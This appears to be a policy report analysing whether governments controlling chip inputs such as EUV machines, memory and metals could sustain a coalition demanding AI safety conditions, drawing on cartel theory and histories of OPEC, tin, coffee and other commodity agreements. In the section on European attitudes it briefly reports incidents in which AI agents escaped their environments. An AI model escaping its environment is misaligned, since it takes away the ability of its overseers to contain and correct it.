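Indonesia has already made access to its nickel ore conditional by requiring foreign companies that wanted the ore to process it in factories there. It banned exports of unprocessed ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 because it had too few smelters, and imposed a complete ban in 2020.

Chinese companies were already the main buyers and had the technology, so they built the smelters. Panourgias and Jiang estimate in *Beyond Nickel* that Indonesia's exports of nickel products rose from $4 billion in 2017 to $38–40 billion in 2024. They attribute this growth to Indonesia's market power, a credible policy, adequate infrastructure and enough capital. They found that the Philippines, Zimbabwe, Namibia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each lacked at least one of the four.

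The condition suited buyers in a way a safety condition would not. A Chinese steelmaker could comply by building a smelter and then earn money from it, and Indonesian officials could easily check that it existed. Under a training limit, the same steelmaker would have to answer for AI developers it has no dealings with. About 83% of Indonesia's nickel output in 2025 went into stainless steel, according to Fulcrum's *Prabowo's Nickel State*, so Indonesia has few direct customers with any influence over AI.

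The EU challenged Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports at the WTO and won in November 2022. Indonesia appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case, and kept the ban. In a trade agreement with the United States finalised in February 2026, Indonesia promised to remove restrictions on exports of critical minerals to the United States. Withholding nickel from American buyers until they accepted a safety condition would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

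### The nickel cartel that nobody joined

At the G20 summit in Bali in November 2022, Indonesia's investment minister, Bahlil Lahadalia, proposed an OPEC-like organisation for nickel to Canada's trade minister. Bloomberg's *Indonesia Wants an “OPEC-like” Organization for Nickel* reports that he approached Australia too. Subarna (2024) found in *Indonesia’s unnecessary bid for nickel cartel crumbles* that no country had expressed a desire to join by May 2024. Officials and industry groups in Canada, Australia and the Philippines saw no benefit for themselves, and Indonesia hadn't made clear what it was offering.

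Their reluctance is easy to understand. Indonesia's smelters were producing so much nickel that the price fell from about $30,000 a tonne in early 2023 to $15,000 in late 2025. Australian mine output dropped by an estimated 54% in 2025 as companies shut unprofitable mines. These producers might have gained from a pact that limited Indonesian output, but they would have had to trust their most aggressive competitor to stick to it.

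Indonesia has struggled to control even its own supply. It planned to let miners extract 298 million tonnes of ore in 2025 but eventually approved 379 million (Caixin, *How Indonesia Cornered the Nickel Market*, 2026). For 2026 it cut the quota to between 260 and 270 million. S&P Global reports that the nickel price rose to between $17,000 and $19,000 earlier in the year, then fell as traders expected the government to relent. On 2 October it reached $15,510, its lowest so far that year (Juwita, *Indonesia mulls nickel smelter moratorium as global supply swells*, 2026).

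Foreign ownership further weakens Indonesia's position. Chinese companies or shareholders control at least 75% of the country's refining capacity. When the government tightened its rules in 2026, some of them began to consider investing in other countries. Duan, Suroyo and Burton (2026) report in *Chinese investors behind Indonesia's nickel boom scout alternatives as policy changes bite* that Tsingshan was considering a major project in Madagascar, and Lygend one in Tanzania. These companies can take their money and expertise to a competitor even if Indonesia stops its ore from leaving the country.

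Battery makers have meanwhile reduced their need for nickel. Lithium iron phosphate batteries contain none and cost about 30% less than nickel-based ones. According to Fulcrum, their share of the world market for electric-car batteries rose from 4% in 2020 to nearly half in 2024. In China, they had more than 80% of the market in the first 11 months of 2025. Nickel-based batteries still give a car more range for the same weight, so some manufacturers will keep buying them. Others have already switched to the cheaper batteries, and a threat to withhold nickel would give the rest another reason to switch.

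## What would keep a coalition's members from defecting?

Members of a cartel stay because restricting supply raises their profits, but members of a safety coalition would lose sales for as long as some buyers rejected the condition, without getting a higher price in return. They would need another reason to stay, such as compensation, a penalty for leaving, or a belief that lower AI risk is worth the lost sales. No supplier's government has yet shown that it holds this belief strongly enough to stay.

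### When staying pays

Economists often treat a cartel as a repeated game, in which each member decides every year whether to keep to the agreement. Suppose a member earns C in each year that everyone cooperates. If it cheats, it earns a larger amount, D, for one year. The others then stop cooperating, and it earns P every year after that. The member weights next year's income by δ relative to this year's, where δ ranges from 0 (only this year matters) to 1 (both years count equally).

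Cooperating for good is worth C ÷ (1 − δ), and cheating is worth D + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Staying is therefore at least as good as cheating if:

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − P)

With D = 14, C = 10 and P = 4, the threshold is 0.4. Most companies value next year's income at far more than 40% of this year's, so this cartel could last. But it might never form, because, as *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) points out, the repeated game also has an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates, since a member that holds back alone achieves nothing.

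In a safety coalition, P is still 4, the ordinary profit from selling to everyone. If some buyers reject the condition, members lose their orders, so let C be 3. The refused buyers would pay a lot to the first member that gave in, so D can stay at 14. The ratio is now 11 ÷ 10, or 1.1. Since δ can't be more than 1, no amount of patience would keep a member from defecting. The usual punishment for cheating is the collapse of the agreement, but here a member would earn more after a collapse (4) than by keeping to the agreement (3).

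Suppliers are tempted to defect only while some buyers refuse the condition, because if every chipmaker accepted it, there would be nobody to supply secretly. ASML also loses little by refusing one buyer while its order book is full, so C would be close to 4 and a small inducement might be enough to keep it from defecting.

When refusing is costly, the inducement has to be larger. The table shows the effect of several inducements worth 5 a year.

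| Safety coalition with D = 14, C = 3, P = 4 | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|
| No inducement | 1.1, so impossible |
| Members that stay receive 5 a year | 0.6 |
| Members that cheat pay 5 a year from then on | 0.6 |
| A member values lower AI risk at 5 a year, and the restriction fails the year after it cheats | 0.73 |
| A member values lower AI risk at 5 a year, but the restriction survives without it | No weight is enough |

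The last row is discouraging because a government can leave, sell to everyone and still enjoy the lower risk if the others would keep the restriction going. It gains by leaving no matter how much it fears AI. Concern about AI keeps a government in the coalition only if it thinks the restriction depends on its participation.

### Catching a member that cheats

The threshold of 0.4 assumes that the others notice cheating within a year. If it takes them *k* years, the condition becomes:

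δ ≥ ((D − C) ÷ (D − P))^(1/k)

With three years of undetected cheating, the cartel's threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.74.

The economist George Stigler thought detection was the central problem of any cartel. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), he assumed that members can't see one another's prices and have to infer secret discounts from customers who switch sellers. But customers also switch for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to playing with a die that may be loaded. If a player expects to lose 30% of rounds, losing 20 of 50 may be bad luck, but losing 400 of 1,000 is reason to suspect the die.

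Stigler also showed why large buyers get most of the secret deals. If rivals have a probability *p* of hearing about any one discount, they hear of at least one out of *n* with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.01, they will almost certainly catch a seller that gives discounts to 1,000 customers. Their chance of catching the seller is 63% if it gives discounts to 100 customers and only 1% if it gives a discount to one.

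The probability of detection, *p*, is close to 1 for the sale of an EUV machine, which needs ASML's engineers on site, so the small number of large buyers in advanced chipmaking is less of a problem for a coalition there than it seems. Spare parts, upgrades and service calls are easier to hide. Stigler noted that sellers often disguise a discount by changing some other term of the deal, and a member of a safety coalition could similarly accept a worthless certificate from a buyer. The other members would then have to prove that the seller knew the certificate was worthless.

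Cheating with metals is much harder to trace. American gallium imports rose during China's ban, for example, but the import figures alone don't identify who broke it.

Stigler's preferred remedy for cheating was to give each seller a fixed market share, inspect output and compensate those who fell short. Pooling sales records also limits cheating. In one of his examples, ten sellers share 100 buyers. A cheat could raise its sales by about 50% before any rival grew suspicious, but by only about 29% if the other nine compared records. A safety coalition should find cheating easier to detect than a private cartel does, because private cartels have to hide such records from competition authorities, while governments could openly require coalition members to publish every export licence and service contract.

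### Why voluntary agreements stay small or shallow

Detecting a breach is of little use if nobody punishes it, and no world authority can force a state to keep an agreement. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that without such an authority, states gain little from an agreement when many countries share a resource.

For example, suppose that each unit of effort to cut pollution is worth 1 to every country, and that making *a* units costs a country a² ÷ 2. A country acting alone makes one unit. Members of a four-country coalition take one another's benefits into account, so each makes four units. Each member then gets 16 from the coalition's 16 units at a cost of 8, for a net gain of 8.

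If one member leaves, the remaining three cut back to three units each. The country that left gets 9 from their units and 1 from its own single unit, which costs it 0.5, so it ends up with 9.5, more than it would get by staying. In a coalition of two, each member gets 2 by staying and 1.5 by leaving, so both stay.

Nordhaus uses a similar model and also finds that only coalitions of two or three identical countries are stable, however many countries there are. Ten countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. Larger agreements can survive if they require little more than members would do anyway. Economists call these shallow agreements.

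A small coalition is less of a problem for lithography than for pollution, because one country can block all new EUV machines. For metals, a small coalition usually fails because buyers can turn to other producers. The greater danger for lithography is that governments might agree on a condition that developers already meet, such as outside testing with no consequences for a bad result. Buyers would accept it and members would lose no sales, so the coalition would last without restraining anyone.

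Barrett's work also raises doubts about whether the threat to dissolve the coalition is credible. One of his models allows only punishments that the remaining members would still want to carry out after a member defects. If Japan left a safety coalition, the others could punish it by lifting their own restrictions, but that would also expose them to the AI risk they had joined to reduce, so Japan could reasonably expect them not to do it.

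Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. If a coalition fined members for secret sales but let them resign freely, a government that wanted to sell could resign first. The middle-power proposal suggests penalties for leaving, which would close this gap. But those penalties would have to be very heavy, and Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

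### Making outsiders pay

Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that stay out. In his model of 15 regions, no region joined when the tariff was zero.

In one example the carbon price is $25 a ton, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year, because its extra spending on cutting emissions would exceed its share of the benefit. With a 4% tariff on imports from outsiders, joining would save it $15.6 billion a year in trade losses and gain it $36.7 billion from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. After subtracting the $8.2 billion cost, the United States would be $44.1 billion a year better off if it joined.

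Such a tariff works because it puts something outside the climate agreement at stake, and because members profit from imposing it. If a safety coalition instead punished a defector by withholding more goods, its own members would lose money too. A tariff on everything the defector exports would be cheaper for them. This is a good reason to recruit countries with large import markets, even if they have no chip inputs to withhold.

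However, Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he would change trade law to forbid retaliation. The United States and China are unlikely to accept such a rule in a dispute over AI.

His results also suggest that asking for too much can backfire. When the club requires a carbon price of $100 a ton, most regions prefer to pay the tariff rather than join, unless the tariff is very high. At medium tariffs, the average global carbon price is lower than if the club had asked for $50. A strict training limit could similarly attract fewer members than a looser one and restrain AI less overall.

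Compensating members creates another problem, because they can keep renegotiating the split. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the split. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the third can then offer one of them a better deal. Nordhaus calls this the "stab-in-the-back syndrome" and rules out side payments in his model to avoid it. A fund to compensate ASML, Tokyo Electron and SK Hynix for lost sales would invite the same bargaining, and a country the coalition couldn't do without could demand most of the money.

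### Whose departure would matter?

A pivotal member is one whose departure alone would make the restriction fail. When members sell the same input, the test for a withheld metal shows who is pivotal. With *m* again the coalition's share of supply and *s* the refused buyers' share of use, a member with a share *a* is pivotal if:

m > 1 − s ≥ m − a

Suppose a coalition controls 95% of a metal's supply and refuses to sell to buyers who together use 10% of it. The coalition must keep more than 90% of the supply to keep those buyers short, so any member with a share of 5% or more can end the restriction by leaving. One member with 3% can leave without doing much damage, but the restriction fails if two such members leave.

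If South Korea refused high-bandwidth memory to buyers who used 40% of the supply, Micron, with 18% of the market, could meet less than half of their needs. Either SK Hynix or Samsung could fill the gap by selling to those buyers, so the refusal would work only if both complied.

When a buyer needs every input, the sole supplier of any one of them can stop production. A coalition withholding new EUV machines therefore depends only on the Netherlands, and the other members mainly share the costs and the retaliation.

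Germany could make defection less profitable by barring Zeiss from supplying mirrors for any machine going to a buyer the coalition has refused. If the Netherlands then left, ASML would soon run out of mirrors for those machines. If Germany left instead, Zeiss could not profit, because ASML would not be building them. Neither government could gain much by defecting alone, which makes Germany the most useful partner the Netherlands could have, although the two could still leave together.

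| Input withheld | Pivotal members |
|---|---|
| New EUV machines, with only the Netherlands refusing | Netherlands |
| New EUV machines, with Germany also refusing mirrors | Neither one alone |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, and Japan if Nikon could expand and win over advanced fabs |
| Photoresist for existing EUV machines | Japan |
| Contract fabrication of leading AI chips | Taiwan |
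| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea |
| Gallium | China |
| Nickel for chips and data centres | None, because the restriction fails anyway |

Unlike refusing to sell new machines, refusing to supply photoresist would stop the machines that fabs already have. A coalition that wanted to cut current production quickly would therefore need Japan's cooperation, or would have to persuade ASML to stop servicing the machines it has sold.

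### How much do these governments fear AI?

The clearest public statement comes from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who devoted part of her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026 to AI risk. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* that she warned about hacking and self-improving models, and pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments. She argued that if the heads of the leading AI companies wanted to slow down, Europe should take the same view.

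Von der Leyen's pledge was much weaker than her warning. She said she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", but she gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, traces the phrase to an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published four days earlier.

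The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), its official list of initiatives from the speech, adds cooperation with like-minded countries on evaluating models, verification and early warning. A safety condition would need all of these. But none of the AI initiatives on the list would make European exports depend on what developers do, so developers would still decide how fast to develop AI.

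Several observers doubted that even this much would follow. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no clear red lines and no credible answer to what it would do about a system that might escape human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, accused the Commission of praising guardrails while helping the industry weaken EU digital rules. Members of the European Parliament were divided, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), and sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe. The developers' location is a serious objection to regulating them directly and the main argument for using ASML.

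Von der Leyen also said that Europe could get the greatest value from frontier AI without building it. *„Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz“* (Rudl, 2026) summarises her message as a call for AI to spread throughout society. A Commission that plans to rely on foreign models has reason not to provoke the countries that supply them.

European policy has remained mixed since the speech. At their first AI summit, held in Dublin in November, EU leaders heard from both Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who warns about its dangers (Stanciuc, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, 2026). Later that month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the US midterm elections. Less than a week later, an EU envoy warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to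 catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

Japan and South Korea are mostly trying to get more AI. Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories and plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, according to Brookings. Even if those chips were only as fast as the older H100, they could pass MIRI's proposed training limit of 10²⁴ operations in under a day. If Japan required foreign developers to follow that limit, it would also have to restrict a project its own government selected. South Korea would face a similar problem because it is funding a competition among domestic groups to build national models.

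Policy advisers have done little to encourage these governments to use their chip inputs to promote AI safety. Brookings opposes any use of these inputs as leverage. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies, none of which involves asking buyers for safety commitments: specialising in part of the supply chain, siding with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or using AI from several sources.

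There is less evidence about the Netherlands and Taiwan. The Dutch government has accepted lost sales for the sake of security by restricting ASML's exports to China, but it did so alongside the United States, which also wanted to restrain China. A safety condition would apply to ASML's largest customers in friendly countries. Taiwan, which depends on American support against China, would be asking TSMC to turn away orders for AI chips. Neither government has publicly indicated that it would make such a sacrifice to reduce AI risk.

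These attitudes could change quickly. Von der Leyen based her warning on recent incidents and on what AI companies were telling her, so a worse incident could make governments more willing to give up sales. But they would then have little time to negotiate a coalition from scratch.

### A government and its own firm

A government that thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile still has to make its companies comply. ASML would lose the sales, while the benefit of lower AI risk would go to people everywhere. In the repeated game, the Dutch government might value that benefit at 5 a year and ASML's shareholders at close to nothing. The government could then meet its threshold of 0.73, while the company's threshold would still be 1.1.

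An export licence requirement lets the Dutch government, rather than ASML, decide whether to supply a customer, but the government would rely on ASML to know which parts and services each customer receives. ASML could also lobby for exceptions, and its executives already argue in public against tighter controls on China. A company with plants abroad can supply buyers from those plants, as JSR's joint venture in Belgium did after Japan's 2019 restrictions. The Dutch government could compensate ASML directly, fine it for breaches, or let coalition inspectors see ASML's service records.

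A change of government can also lead a member to defect. Suppose a cabinet gives next year a weight of 0.9 but sees a one-in-four chance each year that a successor will abandon the coalition. It should then use a weight of 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, which is below the 0.73 it needs. A treaty that took several years to leave would lower that risk and give the other members time to find a replacement supplier or persuade the new government to stay.

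## Why did past commodity agreements hold or collapse?

Commodity agreements usually collapsed because outsiders took their customers or because members could no longer agree on how to share the cost of restricting supply. Members often cheated, but cheating alone ended few agreements. This record is more encouraging for a safety coalition built on lithography than for one built on metals, because ASML has no rival in EUV lithography that could take its customers.

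### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews nine statistical samples, ranging from 23 to 1,348 cartels, and case studies of 19 industries. The average cartel lasted 3.7 to 10 years, depending on the sample. Many collapsed within a year, but 12% to 38% survived for ten years or more. A safety coalition that lasted only as long as a typical cartel would break up well before China could replace EUV machines at scale.

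These averages are only a rough guide. Most of the cartels were groups of private companies, and some are in the data only because prosecutors caught them. Levenstein and Suslow left out state-run cartels such as OPEC because governments also have political aims and can use enforcement tools that companies lack.

Their survey also compares the reasons cartels ended:

| Sample | Cheating or disagreement | War, prosecution or another outside shock | New producers or substitutes |
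|---|---|---|---|
| 23 international cartels, 1819–1964 | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 (some with several causes) | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| 71 international cartels, 1920–1939 | 24% | 61% | 16% |
| 50 cartel episodes from the case studies | cheating under 10%, disagreement about 25% | about 25% | just over 33% |

The first three samples combine secret cheating and open disagreement. In the case studies, which separate the two, cheating ended only three of the 50 episodes. Members quarrelled much more often about how to adjust their agreement when conditions changed. A division of sales that suits everyone one year can look unfair after demand falls or one member builds a new plant.

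In the citric acid cartel of 1991–1995, a company that sold more than its share in one year had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less. The study *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* found that cartels with this kind of compensation scheme were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, although this may be partly because unstable cartels have more cheating to punish.

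A safety coalition would have even more to renegotiate, because it would have to revise its training limit as developers learned to do more with less computing power. Each revision could change which buyers refused the condition and which suppliers lost sales. If members agreed on a compensation formula at the start, they would reduce, but not end, the constant bargaining that led Nordhaus to rule out side payments.

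### OPEC and its quotas

OPEC has existed since 1960, but it has asked little of most of its members. It began assigning production quotas in the early 1980s, and from 1982 to 2009 the group as a whole exceeded them 96% of the time. The nine main members exceeded their quotas by 10% on average, or about 1.8 million barrels a day, more than Libya produced in 2009.

There is little sign that OPEC members who exceeded their quotas still produced less than they would have without them. Changes in quotas explain less than 2% of the month-to-month changes in the nine members' production. Countries that joined OPEC increased their output about as fast in the five years after joining as in the five years before. In a comparison of 42 oil producers that allowed for investment risk, the size of reserves and other factors, OPEC members did not deplete their reserves significantly more slowly than other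 countries.

A critique published by the Council on Foreign Relations questions some of these tests. OPEC may set low quotas because it expects members to exceed them. A country may also join because its oil industry is about to grow, so rising output after it joins does not prove membership had no effect. According to the critique, the test of whether production follows quotas is more persuasive.

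OPEC also lacks most of the tools that other supplier groups used against cheating. Alhajji (2000), in *OPEC cannot manage world oil markets with a price band*, points out that OPEC had no system for checking shipments and no agreed punishment for members that exceeded their quotas. The coffee organisation hired auditors and deducted any excess from a country's next quota. When Zaire left the diamond cartel in 1981, De Beers used its stockpile to push down the price of the kinds of diamonds Zaire produced until the country rejoined.

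A safety coalition could not easily copy De Beers' tactic of flooding the market, because that would mean supplying the buyers it had agreed to refuse. But it could copy the coffee organisation's audits.

### Saudi Arabia's sacrifice

When OPEC did restrict supply, a few members made most of the cuts. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya made about 90% of the cuts in 1973, when Arab exporters also imposed a politically motivated embargo. High prices then encouraged oil companies to develop fields in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico. OPEC's share of world output fell from 56% in 1973 to 30% in 1985.

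Saudi Arabia acted as OPEC's swing producer, the member that adjusts its output to keep the price steady. In the early 1980s it cut production to support the price while most other members pumped as much as they could. Its share of world output fell from 17% in 1981 to 6% in 1985. Late that year it gave up and raised production, and the oil price collapsed in early 1986.

OPEC never regained its 1973 share of world oil output. Output rose by about 28 million barrels a day between 1973 and 2013, and OPEC supplied less than a quarter of the increase. From 2016 it coordinated production with Russia and other non-members as OPEC+. The Cato Institute (2023) put the 13 OPEC members' share of crude oil at about 40%, including 13% for Saudi Arabia. Angola left at the start of 2024 after a dispute over its quota.

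Economists still disagree about whether OPEC is a cartel. In *OPEC and other commodity cartels*, Alhajji and Huettner (2000) compared it with five others and concluded that neither theory nor statistical tests support using OPEC as the standard example of a cartel. They describe it as a dominant producer, Saudi Arabia, plus several groups of countries that behave differently. In *OPEC and World Crude Oil Markets from 1973 to 1994*, they tested several models of the market, and only the one with Saudi Arabia as a dominant firm fitted the data.

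*Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2017) found stronger evidence of market power. The world could have produced the same oil at lower cost by always using the cheapest available fields. The paper estimates that OPEC's market power accounted for $105–163 billion of the extra cost between 1970 and 2014. That estimate can be right even if the quotas did little, because Saudi Arabia has cheap oil and has often held some of it back on its own initiative.

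OPEC's long life is weak evidence that a demanding agreement can last, because OPEC ignored breaches and left most of the production cuts to Saudi Arabia. A safety coalition could survive for decades in either way. If a lithography coalition relied on one member, the Netherlands would give up most of the sales. Its refusal to sell would at least keep the machines from the buyer, whereas buyers could get oil elsewhere when Saudi Arabia cut production, but a Dutch government might still tire of losing the sales.

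### Bauxite, copper and the supply outside

How much a cartel gains from restricting supply depends on what buyers and outside producers do when the price rises. Suppose a cartel has a share *M* of world supply. When the price rises by 1%, buyers worldwide purchase *w*% less and outside producers sell *r*% more. Sales by the cartel then fall by a percentage *e*:

e = (w + (1 − M) × r) ÷ M

Restricting supply raises a cartel's revenue only if *e* is less than 1. Suppose a cartel controls 60% of supply. In the first year, buyers have few alternatives and other producers are short of capacity, so *w* and *r* might both be 0.2. Then *e* is 0.47, and the cartel's revenue rises. A few years later, buyers have adapted and new mines have opened, so *w* might be 0.4 and *r* might be 1. That raises *e* to 1.33, so the same restriction lowers the cartel's revenue.

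Bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, shows how quickly a small group can run into this problem. In 1974 Jamaica and other producers founded the International Bauxite Association, whose members soon mined 85% of the non-communist world's bauxite. Jamaica sharply raised its taxes on production and exports, and the real cost of Jamaican bauxite in the United States roughly doubled by 1976. Suriname imposed similar taxes and Guinea lower ones. Australia, the largest producer, was a member but refused to take part.

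| Share of non-communist bauxite output | 1974 | 1982 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 22% | 12% | 11% |
| Suriname | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Guinea | 11% | 18% | 16% |
| Australia | 28% | 35% | 41% |
| Brazil (not a member) | 1% | 6% | 10% |

If the price elasticity was 0.1 for total bauxite demand and 0.4 for other producers' supply, the elasticity of demand for the whole association's bauxite would have been only 0.19. But Jamaica and Suriname had just 32% of output between them, so the elasticity for their bauxite would have been 1.16. On these assumed figures, the tax lost money for the two countries that imposed it in full, although it would have made money for the association if every member had done so. A recession also reduced demand for bauxite by 6.5% between 1974 and 1982. Jamaica left in 1994, and the association collapsed soon afterwards.

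Copper exporters had even less control of their market. Chile, Peru, Zaire and Zambia founded the Intergovernmental Council of Copper Exporting Countries (CIPEC) in 1967, and other countries joined later. Its members tried to raise the price by cutting production between 1974 and 1976, but they mined only 37% of the world's copper and did not trust one another. Alhajji puts the group's market share at 70%, perhaps because he counts exports rather than mine output. Buyers could also turn to large amounts of scrap that CIPEC did not control. Its members dissolved it in 1988.

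These cases are most relevant to a coalition that would withhold metals, because one producer could undercut the rest, as Australia undercut Jamaica. For EUV machines, *M* is 1, so the formula's term for outside producers is zero and only the buyers' response remains, such as using older DUV machines or buying more upgrades.

### Uranium, the closest match to lithography

The uranium cartel had several of the advantages that ASML has now. Reactors cannot run on another fuel, and opening a new mine takes years. The governments of Canada, France and South Africa supported the cartel, and its members included leading private producers from several countries.

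When the uranium cartel's members first met in 1971, demand was so weak that they could do little more than stop prices from falling further. At the end of 1973, the American agency that enriched most of the non-communist world's uranium began to require orders decades in advance, with heavy penalties for cancellation. Power companies signed up for more enrichment than they needed and then rushed to buy the uranium for it. The cartel's members temporarily stopped selling. The price rose from less than $7 a pound in late 1973 to more than $40 by mid-1976.

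Demand fell once the power companies realised how much they had over-ordered. They scaled back their plans for new reactors and used up their stocks, while new mines opened and geologists found rich deposits in Canada and Australia. After about five very profitable years, the inflation-adjusted price was back where it had started.

ASML now loses little money by turning away a buyer because its order book is full, but that may be just as temporary. A coalition that forms during the boom should therefore agree in advance on what it will do in a slump.

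### The tin default of October 1985

The International Tin Agreement tried to keep the price of tin between a floor and a ceiling. *Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory 1990) describes how it worked. Six producing and nine consuming countries founded it, and it took effect in 1956. Its council could limit members' exports, or use a buffer stock to buy tin when the price was low and sell it when the price was high. Producers and consumers each had 1,000 votes, and important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes on both sides.

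The tin agreement worked moderately well for more than 20 years. Up to 1979, the price stayed within the target range about 70% of the time. Some economists give more of the credit to US sales from a military stockpile, which had once equalled two years of world tin consumption, than to the agreement.

Members of the tin agreement increasingly disagreed about its purpose. High-cost producers such as Bolivia wanted it to raise their income, while most consumers wanted only a stable price. Bolivia and the United States left when the sixth agreement began in 1982, and Brazil, which had the world's lowest costs, had never joined. Consumption had fallen to 85% of production in 1981, but the council still raised its target price.

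Members then reduced their exports by almost 40% for three years. Brazil increased its exports by more than half in 1984, to 14,278 tonnes, and smugglers in Southeast Asia sold about the same amount. Together they supplied more than a fifth of world exports. To keep the price above its floor, the council bought almost 61,000 tonnes of tin between 1982 and 1984, about a third of what the world used in a year.

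The International Tin Council bought tin to defend a floor price, largely with loans in pounds. But the floor was set in Malaysian ringgits, which moved with the dollar. As the pound weakened, the floor rose from about £7,000 a tonne in mid-1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985, so the council had to borrow more for each tonne it bought. When the pound recovered, the sterling price of tin fell, which reduced the value of the metal the council had pledged to its banks.

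Canada and other consumers wanted to lower the floor price. Malaysia had enough votes to block this alone, and did. On 24 October 1985 the International Tin Council announced that it had run out of money, with debts of about £900 million. Its 22 member governments refused to pay, and British courts ruled that they didn't have to. Mines closed around the world, and tens of thousands of miners lost their jobs.

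*The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concluded that an agreement must set realistic prices and control a high share of production. The remaining producers then tried to limit exports without the consumers, but Brazil and China, which produced around 40% of the world's tin in 1989 according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut*, stayed out. Thoburn, in *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, found that sales by these two countries did much to make the export limits ineffective.

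The tin council's voting rules and finances are as relevant to a safety coalition as Brazil's mines. If one member can block any change to a training limit, the limit may stay in force long after most members think it is wrong. A fund to compensate suppliers would also need governments that are legally bound to finance it. Otherwise ASML could give up years of sales in return for compensation that the fund has no money to pay.

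### Coffee and the help of consumers

Importing countries did far more to enforce the coffee agreement. According to the United Nations treaty record, 26 exporting countries with 89.5% of world exports had joined by the time the agreement entered into force in July 1963. The main consuming countries joined too. Each exporting member received a quota for its sales to importing members, based on its past share of the market.

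Every coffee shipment from a member country needed a certificate of origin, and importing members enforced this by turning away other members' coffee if it arrived without one (Bilder, 1963). The certificates also let the coffee organisation add up each country's exports and detect breaches, as the US Senate Finance Committee noted. An exporter that sold too much therefore had to hide the excess from customs officers in the countries where it most wanted to sell.

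Importers also had to deal with producers that stayed out of the coffee agreement. The U.S. Code's *Importation of coffee under International Coffee Agreement, 1983* allowed the president to limit coffee from non-members and ban uncertified coffee from members. By the 1980s the agreement covered nearly 95% of world coffee trade, according to the Senate Finance Committee.

Consumers had their own reasons to agree to higher coffee prices. *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli, 1995) reports that the Kennedy administration feared economic failure in Latin America would spread communism. American coffee importers also worried about losing their supplies. The United States bought more than half of world coffee imports in 1960, so its support was essential.

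The economist Coggins regards coffee as the standout among five major commodity agreements and the other four as modest successes at best. Foli finds that none of the coffee agreements kept prices stable for long. Both can be right, since the coffee agreements restricted exports in a fairly orderly way but didn't end the cycle of shortage and surplus.

The coffee quotas had two weaknesses that grew over time. They were based on past exports, so they held back countries that wanted to export more and made it hard for buyers to get more of the kinds of coffee they preferred. Global Coffee Report's *Information central* quotes a large German trader saying in July 1989 that the agreement had failed because it could not adapt to a changing market. The quotas also covered only sales to importing members, so exporters could sell their surplus to non-members, often at a lower price.

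Exporters and importers failed to renew the coffee quotas in 1989, and by 1992 coffee prices were at their lowest in 20 years. The American coffee industry had changed its mind, and its trade association now told the government it preferred free trade. The US government was probably also less afraid of communism in Latin America.

In 1993, 28 producing countries with nearly 90% of world supply agreed to hold back part of their exports without help from consumers. The price rose from less than 70 cents a pound to more than a dollar within eight months. Foli doubted that this would last, and one analyst at the time called the agreement "an honesty plan".

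A safety coalition could copy the certificates. Governments could allow imports of AI chips, or sales of AI services, only with proof that the developer had accepted the safety condition. A supplier could still earn money by secretly serving a chipmaker that the coalition had cut off, but there would be fewer places to sell the chips. The import restrictions in the middle-power draft would work similarly. But importing countries would be giving up something useful, as coffee drinkers were, and might drop the restrictions once the threat seemed less urgent.

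### Congo's cobalt

The Democratic Republic of the Congo is now testing what one dominant producer can do alone. It mined about 70% of the world's cobalt in 2023 and has 55% of the reserves, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Crisis to Cooperation*. In February 2025, after the price had fallen very low, the government suspended all cobalt exports. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half of what the country mined in 2024. The price more than doubled during 2025.

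Congo sets its cobalt export quotas alone, so it has no partners that could cheat, but the companies that mine its cobalt want to sell more. Most Congolese cobalt is mined together with copper, so mines that keep producing copper also pile up cobalt they can't export. Companies then have a reason to lobby for larger quotas, and smugglers have cobalt to sell.

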